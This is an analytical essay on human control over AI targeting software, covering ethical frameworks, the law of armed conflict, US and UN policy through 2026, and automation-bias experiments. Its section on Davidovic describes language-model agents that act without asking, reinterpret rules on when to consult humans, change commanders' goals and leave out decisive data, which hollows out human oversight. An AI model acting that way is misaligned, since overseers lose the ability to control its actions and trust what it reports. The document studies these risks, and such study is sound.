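An engineer cannot carry out the instruction "respond to the relevant human moral reasons". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, translated the two conditions into four properties that a team could work towards. They are engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, and their examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants. The last column of the table applies the properties to the officer's list.

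| Property | What it requires | How the ranked list could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operating domain | Designers state where the system can work and where people ought to use it, and the software stays within those limits | The designers meant it for depots in open country, but nothing prevents its use in a city |
| Compatible representations | People and software have matching models of the task and of each other's abilities and limits | The officer misunderstands what the score measures |
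| Ability and authority | People have the skill, information, time and power to act on their responsibility | The officer may reject any target but has 20 seconds and one photograph |
| Links from actions to people | For each action of the software, one can find the human decisions behind it, and the people who made them knew their moral weight | After a wrong strike, nobody can find out who chose the cut-off score |

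A mismatch in representations can do great harm without anyone noticing. Suppose the software examines 1,000 buildings, of which 10 are weapons stores, and gives one building a score of 90. The score means that the building looks more suspicious than 90 percent of the others, but the officer reads it as a 90 percent chance that the building is a weapons store. A hundred buildings score 90 or higher, so even if all 10 weapons stores are among them, the other 90 are something else.

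Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. They give the example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. They conclude that final authority doesn't empower anyone who lacks the ability to use it. An approver whose formal role exceeds their actual control is in the same position.

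The group considers a system that completely lacks any of the four properties not to be under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. How much of each is enough depends on the setting. The researchers developed the properties through structured discussion and illustrated them, but did not test whether they improve decisions. The properties are most useful as a checklist for finding possible problems.

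### When reasons don't settle the choice

The bakery was an easy case because everyone agrees it should not be on the list. Ranking often involves choices on which reasonable people differ, and Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that tracking has no good way of dealing with such choices.

Kozlovski relies on an observation by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may have good reasons for both. Neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal in value, as if one could toss a coin. The reasons make both acceptable but don't determine which to choose. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and distinguishes it from a lack of information. His military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages. The commanding officer might negotiate or punish, and has to weigh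 justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to think that the officer could give each consideration a numerical weight and calculate the best response.

Targeting involves many such choices. A commander might have two lawful targets, a bridge and a fuel depot. Destroying the bridge would delay an enemy column by two days and endanger about four civilians. Destroying the depot would delay it by five days and endanger about twelve. Some careful commanders would choose the bridge and others the depot. If the software ranks the bridge first, it is hard to say whether it has tracked the relevant reasons, because there is no correct ranking to compare its output with.

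Kozlovski examines three remedies from the literature and finds that none of them works:

- The system could respond only to good reasons and ignore whatever else people happen to want. But the reasons for the bridge and the depot are both good.
- Designers could limit the system to a moral operating domain. This might exclude schools and hospitals, but it would leave the bridge and the depot.
- The system could give every reason a number that shows how closely it should influence behaviour. The numbers would settle every case, but they would require a common unit for civilian lives and days of delay, and there may not be one.

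Article 36 made a related point in 2013 about the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. The group wrote that nobody can explain at what point the harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgement. A program that ranks the bridge above the depot already applies some weighting of civilian harm against military advantage, whether a person chose that weighting or it emerged from training.

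Testers can still check for some failures of tracking. However one weighs lives against delay, a ranking is wrong if it includes a bakery, or if it favors the target that is more dangerous to strike when two are otherwise alike. But testers can't certify the order of targets that involve real trade-offs.

Kozlovski also worries that users who see good reasons for several options may feel they have no grounds to contest the one at the top, and gradually stop contesting anything. Even a true explanation, such as "The bridge, because fewer civilians are nearby", may not help, because it doesn't explain why eight fewer people in danger should outweigh three more days of delay. One proposal is that software should make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski replies that the software would be of little use if these cases are common. That seems too pessimistic for targeting, since the screen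 could still show both targets with their estimated delay and danger, in no particular order. How often targeting staff face such choices is unknown, and Kozlovski calls for case studies to find out.

### Agents that decide what to look for

The software in the examples so far does a fixed job, such as scoring buildings. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, considers agents built on large language models, which work out for themselves what the job involves. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. An agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, looks at the results, and repeats this until it judges that it has finished.

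She is mainly concerned with data fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. With older software, programmers had to decide in advance what should trigger an alert. With an agent, a commander could say in the middle of an operation that there may be a hostage in one of these trucks and ask which one. The agent might notice that three cameras had each caught a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes, although nobody had told it to look for blue. Davidovic attributes this usefulness to four features, and argues that each of them also takes something away from the people in charge:

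- **Initiative.** An agent that isn't confident about a possible target can send another drone or try another sensor without asking anyone. It also decides when to ask.
- **Interpretation.** It reads patrol reports, intercepted messages and video together and decides which contradictions matter. Even if programmers write a rule on when to consult a human, the language model may have to interpret the rule.
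- **Goal-directed behaviour.** Given the order to keep control of the air over a sector, it sets its own smaller goals and reorders them when a new aircraft appears. In doing so, it may change what the commander meant.
- **Dynamic memory.** It may raise its estimate of a threat because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. Two situations that look identical to the operator can then get different treatment, and the operator can't easily tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

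Davidovic doesn't claim to describe a known system. She finds no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril battle-management software on which she bases her description, has a language model at its centre. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support, up to "kill chain execution". A few days later, the Pentagon's innovation unit offered a $100 million prize for software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for autonomous vehicles.

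She thinks every account of human control must at least require human judgement to be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. An attack does not meet this requirement merely because it would not have taken place without somebody's click. In most cases, forces hit one target rather than another mainly because of the data fusion and intelligence analysis. If an AI agent takes the initiative and interprets the data at that stage, human judgement no longer explains the outcome, and the person who later approves the attack has little left to decide. She concludes that such agents are incompatible with the human judgement required by international proposals on military AI.

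Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they develop and test the agent. She agrees that humans needn't decide at every step, but says that at some point their judgement is too far from the outcome to count. Because the agent sets its own goals and changes its plans, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's explains what it finally does. This argument is convincing for the choice of a particular target, but less so for what the agent never does. If developers build in a fixed block on every site on the no-strike list, and the language model cannot interpret or lift it, their decision fully explains why the agent didn't nominate the hospital.

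Davidovic also rejects the objection that people could supervise the agent while it works, because it does far too much, too quickly, for a person to follow. The supervisor would need another AI system to interpret the work, and would end up judging that system's behaviour instead of the targets. She extends this argument to checks after the event, but it is weaker there because people can learn something without following every step. They could use the raw data to investigate 100 randomly chosen nominations. This could reveal a bad system, although it wouldn't protect the people in a particular house. If 1 nomination in 20 is wrong and the investigators recognise errors when they see them, they have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one, but the chance falls below 10 percent if only 1 in 1,000 is wrong.

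The most important objection for an approver is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic replies with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor brings charges. One would explain this injustice by pointing to the officer's omission, not to the prosecutor's signature. Davidovic thinks that an approver who reasons from data selected by an agent is in the prosecutor's position.

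The analogy works because the prosecutor has no other source. If a second detective had found the video and shown it to her, she would have dropped the case, and her judgement would explain why an innocent person went free. An approver with independent information can stop a wrong attack. Even without it, an approver can see some errors on the screen, like the eight farm lorries among the analyst's 20 detections. So Davidovic goes too far when she says that reasoning over a subset chosen by an agent does not amount to human judgement in any substantive sense. How much the approver's judgement can explain the outcome depends on what else the approver knows and has time to check.

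The analogy understates her case in another respect. Approvers have always depended on human analysts, who also leave things out. But the police officer is a person, and a court can question and punish him or her. When an agent leaves out the decisive fact, there may be nobody who decided to leave it out. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, agents threaten tracing even where a well-informed approver could still preserve some tracking.

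Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She recommends that governments stop treating human judgement as the central safeguard where it can't serve that purpose, because a nominal sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" and distracts from better protection. She would instead focus on new testing methods, parts of the agent that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She thinks human control can still make some weapons safer, for example where software merely recognises objects for a one-way attack drone.

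### Control through limits set in advance

Davidovic's recommendations come close to the view that people do their most valuable work before the attack, a view she had rejected as an answer to her argument. She regards this earlier work as a way to reduce danger where control has been lost, while others regard it as control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise the dispute as it stood in 2018. The lawyer Mark Roorda held that armed forces preserve meaningful control over autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures, with proper planning and a careful choice of weapon. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against such weapons, insisted that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

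An ordinary air strike lends some support to Roorda. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) retells an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof in which a pilot attacks a military compound at night, through thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. The pilot flies to the area but never sees the compound. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, and satellite navigation guides them down. Although the pilot is firmly in the loop, nearly everything that makes the attack right or wrong was decided on the ground beforehand.

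Umbrello concludes that control exists at two levels, and that it is a mistake to look for it in the last person to touch the weapon. At the operational level, the armed force as an organisation exercises control through its planning, legal checks and rules of engagement. At the design level, engineers build the weapon so that it meets the conditions of tracking and tracing. The levels depend on each other, because planners can't choose a suitable weapon without knowing how it behaves, and engineers can't build one that respects the planners' intentions without knowing what these are. If there is control at both levels, Umbrello sees no problem even with a fully autonomous weapon.

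There are good reasons to count limits set in advance as meaningful human control. A commander who spends weeks on the criteria for an attack may think more carefully than an officer with 20 seconds per target. Testers can also run the software on thousands of known cases and measure its errors before anyone relies on it. If 5 percent of its nominations are wrong, every 2,000 nominations include 100 errors, and an approver who catches half of them leaves 50. If the commander instead raises the cut-off score until only 2 percent are wrong, 40 errors remain without any approver, so in this example the limit set in advance prevents more wrong attacks than the approver does. Using both measures would leave 20 if the approver still caught half, though people may catch a smaller share when errors become rare.

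Control through testing and limits can't replace the approver, however. The commander has chosen how many wrong attacks to expect but doesn't know which ones they will be. The 2 percent figure also holds only as long as the fighting resembles the test cases. If it stops doing so, the software may repeat the same mistake at every target. Horowitz and Scharre, who are sympathetic to this kind of control, say autonomous weapons carry a particular danger that one malfunction could lead to many wrong attacks.

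Umbrello's argument also has the same weakness as the earlier exception for targets chosen in advance, because software may have chosen them. Umbrello concedes that planning may not be enough when a weapon, especially one on the ground, has to adapt to a changing situation.

Preset limits can replace individual approval only to the extent that people can specify in advance what would make an attack wrong. For a ship's gun like Phalanx, the limits cover most of what could go wrong, and the crew can switch the gun off when friendly aircraft are nearby. Whether it would be wrong to attack a house where a suspected fighter sleeps depends partly on who else is there that night. A cut-off score does not account for that, so someone has to find out before the attack and have the power to stop it.

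## What law and military policy require of the human

The law of armed conflict binds states and people, not machines, so an officer who approves a target nominated by software has the same legal duties as one who selects a target without it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties in the most detail and addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept its basic rules on sparing civilians, proportionality and precautions as customary law. National policies and UN drafts add requirements, most of which concern weapons rather than software that advises people.

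### Legal duties before an attack

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. States generally understand "feasible" as what is practically possible at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations, so attackers must check more when they have more time and equipment. Suppose software nominates a warehouse as a rocket store with a score of 85. Since the warehouse will not move, an officer who has a drone available to inspect it but approves the target on the score alone has skipped a feasible check. Much less may be feasible if the target is a launcher about to drive off. Even then, in case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and that a home or school is not in military use. The protocol doesn't express doubt as a percentage, so a fixed score cannot determine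 whether doubt remains.

Officers may rely on other people's work, since nobody could verify everything personally. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia assessed whether an attack was disproportionate by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. By that standard, an officer could rely on a program with a known, low error rate in similar conditions, much as they would rely on an experienced analyst. An officer who has never seen the program's error rate has little basis for judging how reliable its scores are.

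Armed forces often describe this software as merely an aid to people, so it has been regulated less than autonomous weapons. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) reject that description. They argue that the speed and scale of the recommendations, errors in the systems and users' biases could lead to violations of the law, especially of the duty to take precautions, and that these factors deserve most attention in combination. Their legal analysis of reported uses identifies ways the law could be broken but does not measure how often that happens.

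Speed makes it particularly hard to say what is feasible. If one officer receives 300 nominations in a ten-hour shift, or one every two minutes, that officer can't spend ten minutes checking each. But the protocol also binds those who plan attacks, and they could have allowed ten minutes per nomination by assigning five officers or by sending the one officer only 60 nominations. The protocol doesn't settle how far a force may rely on a shortage of time that it created itself. The better reading is that it may do so only if the military situation required the pace, because otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

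Under the rule of proportionality, the military advantage that attackers weigh against civilian harm must be concrete and direct. Software can help assess the harm by estimating how many people are in a building, but the advantage depends on what the attack would achieve. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, warns that reliance on computational models may displace the qualitative judgement that the rule requires and make civilian harm seem normal. *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, makes a similar argument about numerical thresholds, which can steer commanders towards the software's choice.

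A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths can't replace weighing those deaths against the military advantage of an attack, whoever does the weighing. With a limit of ten, for example, an attack expected to kill nine people in order to destroy one lorry would pass, although it could well be unlawful. An attack expected to kill eleven would exceed the limit, although it might stop an imminent bombardment of a town and could be lawful. The limit is still useful for deciding which cases go to a more senior officer.

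Attackers must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. An approver therefore needs a way to receive new information after approving an attack. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires people to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The analyst who sees only 20 of 500 detections may do everything possible to follow this rule, but whoever set the filter has prevented the analyst from considering the other 480.

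None of these duties specifies a minimum review time or requires a person to approve each target nomination separately. Armed forces set such details in their own policies.

### Directive 3000.09 and software that only nominates

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous weapons, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Hardware and software tests, training and doctrine are supposed to give sufficient confidence that the weapons will work as intended. People who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

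The Pentagon has deliberately left "appropriate" open because, according to the Congressional Research Service, no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. On this view, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they needn't control it by hand. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that the 2023 revision kept the wording of the 2012 version and missed a chance to clarify it.

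Software that only nominates targets probably falls outside the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on such policy at the Pentagon, put decision support in this excluded group. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they distinguish between the decision to start an operation, the targeting process during it, and the use of a weapon against a chosen target. Decision-support systems belong to the targeting process, which comes before the use of a weapon.

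This boundary can separate tools that do the same job. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise possible targets and point them out to an operator, provided the operator selects which to engage. If a launcher's own computer marks three vehicles and the operator picks one, the rule on human judgement applies to the design. If a program on a distant server marks the same vehicles and an officer sends the coordinates of one to the launcher, the rule probably does not apply to the program, although the officer may have less information than the operator. CSIS's proposal to count the whole chain of software as a weapon system would close this gap. Horowitz and Kahn's distinction usefully keeps weapons tests focused on weapons, but it leaves software tests to some other policy.

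On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum links the update to faster adoption of AI and respect for the chain of command, but does not prescribe wording on human judgement. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published a new version, though it could have issued one without publishing it, so the January 2023 version remains the best public evidence of the policy.

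The same memorandum ordered a separate policy, also within 90 days, on governing AI in national security systems generally. That policy could apply to targeting software whether or not it is classified as a weapon. Some members of Congress want firmer rules. In June 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* described a proposal to govern the decision-support tools that the Pentagon had just used to plan strikes in Iran. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee had approved its own rules.

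### The UN drafts on human judgement and control

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 working out what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons might contain. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. States were to ensure it by several measures:

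- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example because they limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission.
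- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

Most of these are limits that people set before an attack, and none requires a person to approve each target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, reports that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked at an earlier consultation whether people must always exercise direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether they can sometimes exercise it indirectly beforehand. The draft leaves room for indirect control.

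The draft also says states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Other clauses recommend training and understandable interfaces. The bias clause addresses the right problem but sets no test of success, so a state could claim to comply after giving its operators a one-hour lecture. The draft covers weapons that need no human intervention to attack, but automation bias matters at least as much when a person has to approve each nomination. Because the draft was provisional until states had agreed on everything, the clause shows what negotiators were discussing rather than what states had committed to.

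The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening it. They cut references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four cuts affect the approver most, because someone who can't predict or explain what a machine does has trouble judging when to overrule it. Without traceability, investigators will also struggle to find out why the machine chose a target.

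Negotiators also argued over word order. Three days before the report's adoption, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The wording became "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Another automatic transcript records that Turkey was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control. Because a state could accept the phrase while holding that it adds nothing to existing law, the agreement doesn't reveal much about what an operator must do.

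### Whether the UN text covers decision support

The adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A program that only nominates targets does not fit this description because it cannot attack them. Whether it fits is less clear once someone connects it to a weapon.

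The international lawyer Aurel Sari explains why in the EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" suggests a looser connection. In a network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may analyse the data, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack. Sari notes that this combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to tell in advance which components belong to the weapon. Analytical software might then count as part of a weapon, and states bound by Additional Protocol I might have to review its legality before using it.

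The chair told delegates that the new wording meant much the same as the old, but he also recorded an understanding that a system's capability matters, whatever its purpose or main function. The wording could therefore cover some systems that wait for human approval. For example, a chain of software might find a vehicle, choose a missile and send it the coordinates, then wait for an officer to press "approve" only because of a setting. If the operators can switch off that setting, the chain is arguably capable of attacking without intervention, even while the officer is approving every strike. The chain isn't capable of this if the missile physically can't launch until a person turns a key. The report doesn't settle such cases, and states that dislike the broader reading can point to the chair's assurance that little had changed.

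The chair also distinguished a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category of targets within which the system decides what to hit. A weapon that picks objects from such a category can still count as autonomous. The distinction depends on a human choice, which may be very slight. If software nominated the formation and an officer accepted it in ten seconds, it is doubtful whether people determined the target "themselves" in any meaningful sense.

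The ICRC accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation, but its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) went further, proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out objects whose status depends on their use, such as a civilian bus, which can be a lawful target while it carries troops but not after it returns to carrying civilians. The proposals would not cover software that recommends people or buses as targets to an officer who then orders an ordinary air strike, although that software can make the same mistakes.

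### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Many wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. According to Jurist, a legal news service, opposition from major military powers including the United States and Russia prevented those negotiations. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governed the technology. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

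*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of bargaining from a treaty supporter's point of view. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions were gone, reportedly because Russia objected. The Swiss foreign ministry nevertheless called the outcome a significant step forward. The new mandate keeps the subject on the agenda, but any member can still block a binding text at the end.

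### Political commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is broader than the UN drafts; the State Department explained that military AI includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. That describes the approver's problem better than anything in the UN drafts. However, the declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors to check whether anyone follows it.

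A US account of talks with China in November 2026 is harder to assess. The Reuters article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) attributes the claim to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can say which decisions the agreement covers, or whether a person must select the target, approve it or merely be able to stop the attack. The two governments may well have a common aim, but Bessent's remark is weak evidence of any duty on Chinese or American officers.

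### Flexible wording and brief approvals

There is a good case for flexible language. A crew defending a ship may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while planners can study a refinery for weeks. A rule that required ten minutes of deliberation per target would leave the ship defenceless, yet ten minutes might be far too little before a strike on a block of flats. Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on how people choose to use a weapon, which makes any yes-or-no rule crude. Vague wording also allows states with different forces and legal obligations to support the same text.

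Almost any approval can meet such an open standard. A force can call the procedure appropriate whether an officer has 20 seconds, a score and one photograph, or a board spends three weeks on the evidence. A critic can't easily prove otherwise, because no text lists what the approver must know. The wording of the US directive makes this worse because it requires a design that *allows* people to exercise judgement, which a weapon can do even if its operator is too rushed or too trusting to do so. The duty to take appropriate care covers some of this gap, but "appropriate" is open to interpretation there too.

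The argument for flexibility supports setting different requirements for different operations, but it doesn't justify leaving them unstated. A force could write down, for each kind of attack, what the approver must see, how long the check normally takes and who may shorten it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's "if-then" rules have this form. Such rules would be especially useful in coalitions. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, points out that Australia's partners use different formulas for human judgement. An officer may have only seconds to authorise a target nominated by another country, and without such rules would have to guess what that country's staff considered an appropriate check.

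### Policy on paper and in practice

Even a precise rule shows only what people are supposed to do, and outsiders have little information on how the Pentagon applies its rules. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet required this review. Perhaps no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review, which the directive permits in cases of urgent military need. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the revised directive, the Pentagon declined to discuss particular weapons. It was still saying little about the reviews in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

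In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes this and his next point, that AI can shorten work from hours or even days to seconds. Public statements like these do not show what the officers saw before they decided, how long they looked, or how often they rejected a wrong target nomination.

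## Experiments on people who receive targeting advice

In a laboratory, researchers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many of them people reject, which measures how much control people actually have. Most experiments on targeting are small and use simplified tasks, often with students, and no one dies if a participant makes a mistake. These experiments can still show how often people accept a bad recommendation and what kind of software makes that more likely.

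### Information or a recommendation

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared software that only informs people with software that recommends a choice. In a simplified version of the steps between finding a target and shooting at it, 18 participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software organised the relevant information. Three others recommended pairings, ranging from a full list to a single best choice. The researchers set the software to be right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

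When the software was right, people decided faster than they did unaided. When it was 80 percent reliable, wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy more than wrong information did. When it was 60 percent reliable, both kinds of error reduced accuracy.

The difference at 80 percent probably arose because participants who receive information still have to work out the choice themselves. If the screen lists the distance from each friendly unit to each enemy unit, and one distance is wrong, the participant has to compare the figures before choosing and may notice that one doesn't fit the map. If the screen names a pairing instead, the participant can accept it without looking at the distances. The results at 60 percent suggest that information protects people only up to a point, because nobody can reason their way to a good choice when too much of the information is false.

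### What more automation does to performance

A 2014 meta-analysis combined this experiment with 17 others. Few of the 18 involved weapons. In most, volunteers, usually students, supervised simulated industrial processes, aircraft or vehicles. Each experiment compared at least two arrangements, which the researchers ranked from least to most automated. An arrangement ranked higher if the software worked at a higher level within a stage, or if it took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

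They then checked whether results rose or fell with the ranking. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means it showed no consistent direction.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
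| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked, but left them worse at doing the job themselves when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The effect on workload varied: more automation lightened the load in six experiments, made no difference in four, and made the work much more demanding in two. An army that buys targeting software therefore can't assume that the people who approve targets will have time to spare.

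The usual problem for an approver, however, is a wrong nomination, which is harder to notice than a breakdown. If the software nominates a bakery as a weapons store, the screen looks the same as it does for a correct nomination. The meta-analysis counted errors of omission and commission as signs of poor awareness. Of its 11 experiments on awareness, five found that it got worse with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The evidence is therefore weakest on whether approvers miss wrong nominations, the failure that matters most for approval.

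The researchers separately examined six experiments that compared software for analysing information with software that went on to choose an action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with recovery from breakdowns fell to −0.90. They concluded that automation becomes much riskier at the boundary between the two. People who have to choose for themselves must first understand the situation, and that understanding helps them when the software fails. In targeting, the boundary lies between showing an analyst what is at a site and recommending that the analyst nominate it.

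Concern about the boundary is reasonable, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured how people recovered from a breakdown, so the figure is an average of two results. The method also counted whether differences were statistically significant and ignored how large they were, so a commander can't use it to estimate how many more mistakes to expect.

One of the 18 experiments, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, doesn't fit the boundary neatly. Its 30 participants worked with a simulation in which the automation sometimes failed. They recovered less well from failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. But when the computer made the choice, they had better awareness of the situation and a lower workload. They performed worse when they and the computer drew up the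 options together than when either did so alone. This suggests that mixing human and machine work is not always safer than dividing it cleanly.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt such predictions partly because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. They would rather study real work and draw principles from it. This matters for targeting because an approver may depend on hundreds of colleagues, a condition that none of the 18 experiments reproduces.

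### Four drones and a veto

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested what happens when a weapon fires unless somebody objects. Sheridan had helped to devise the ten-level scale in 1978, and the experiment used four of its levels. Twelve people, most of them air force officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones with 19 targets to destroy in half an hour. Every participant worked at a single level, which left only three people for each:

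- At level 1, a table listed the targets and the times for attacking them.
- At level 2, a coloured timeline showed the same information.
- At level 4, the software also marked periods when the operator would have too much to do, and recommended postponing particular targets.
- At level 6, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself. A box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand, and the operator could use it to veto the action.

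At the first three levels, the operators gave the orders to arm and fire. Everyone did one quiet session with seven changes of plan and one busy session with 13.

The operators with a veto did best on several measures. In the busy session they scored significantly higher than the level 4 group, but not significantly higher than the other two groups. Their drones spent the least time waiting for instructions. They also understood the current situation best, but were no better than the others at anticipating what would happen next.

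Some of the changes of plan withdrew a target from the list, and a red message and a sound alerted the operator. Each operator nominally had five chances over the two sessions to destroy a withdrawn target by mistake, or about 60 for the whole group. They destroyed eight, seven of them in the busy session. These were targets that the current orders no longer allowed anyone to attack, although the study's summary uses the word "friendly" for them.

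The people who fired every weapon by hand (level 1) destroyed the most withdrawn targets, followed by the veto group and then the groups at levels 2 and 4. There were only eight mistakes across four groups of three, so the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.878). The experiment is therefore not good evidence against vetoes, although the veto group's result has made it look like such evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators with a veto became complacent, while those at level 1 were too busy and fell into a routine of scanning the screens. Both explanations are plausible, but the numbers are far too small to confirm either.

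Operators lost 45 points for destroying a withdrawn target, as many as they earned for an average correct strike. One additional permitted strike could therefore make up for a forbidden one. Anyone who thinks a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed target would need a different scoring system, and might rank the four levels differently.

The experiment also left out level 5, which requires approval, because the researchers considered it similar to level 6. The results therefore can't show whether people stop more wrong attacks when they must approve each one than when they can only veto it.

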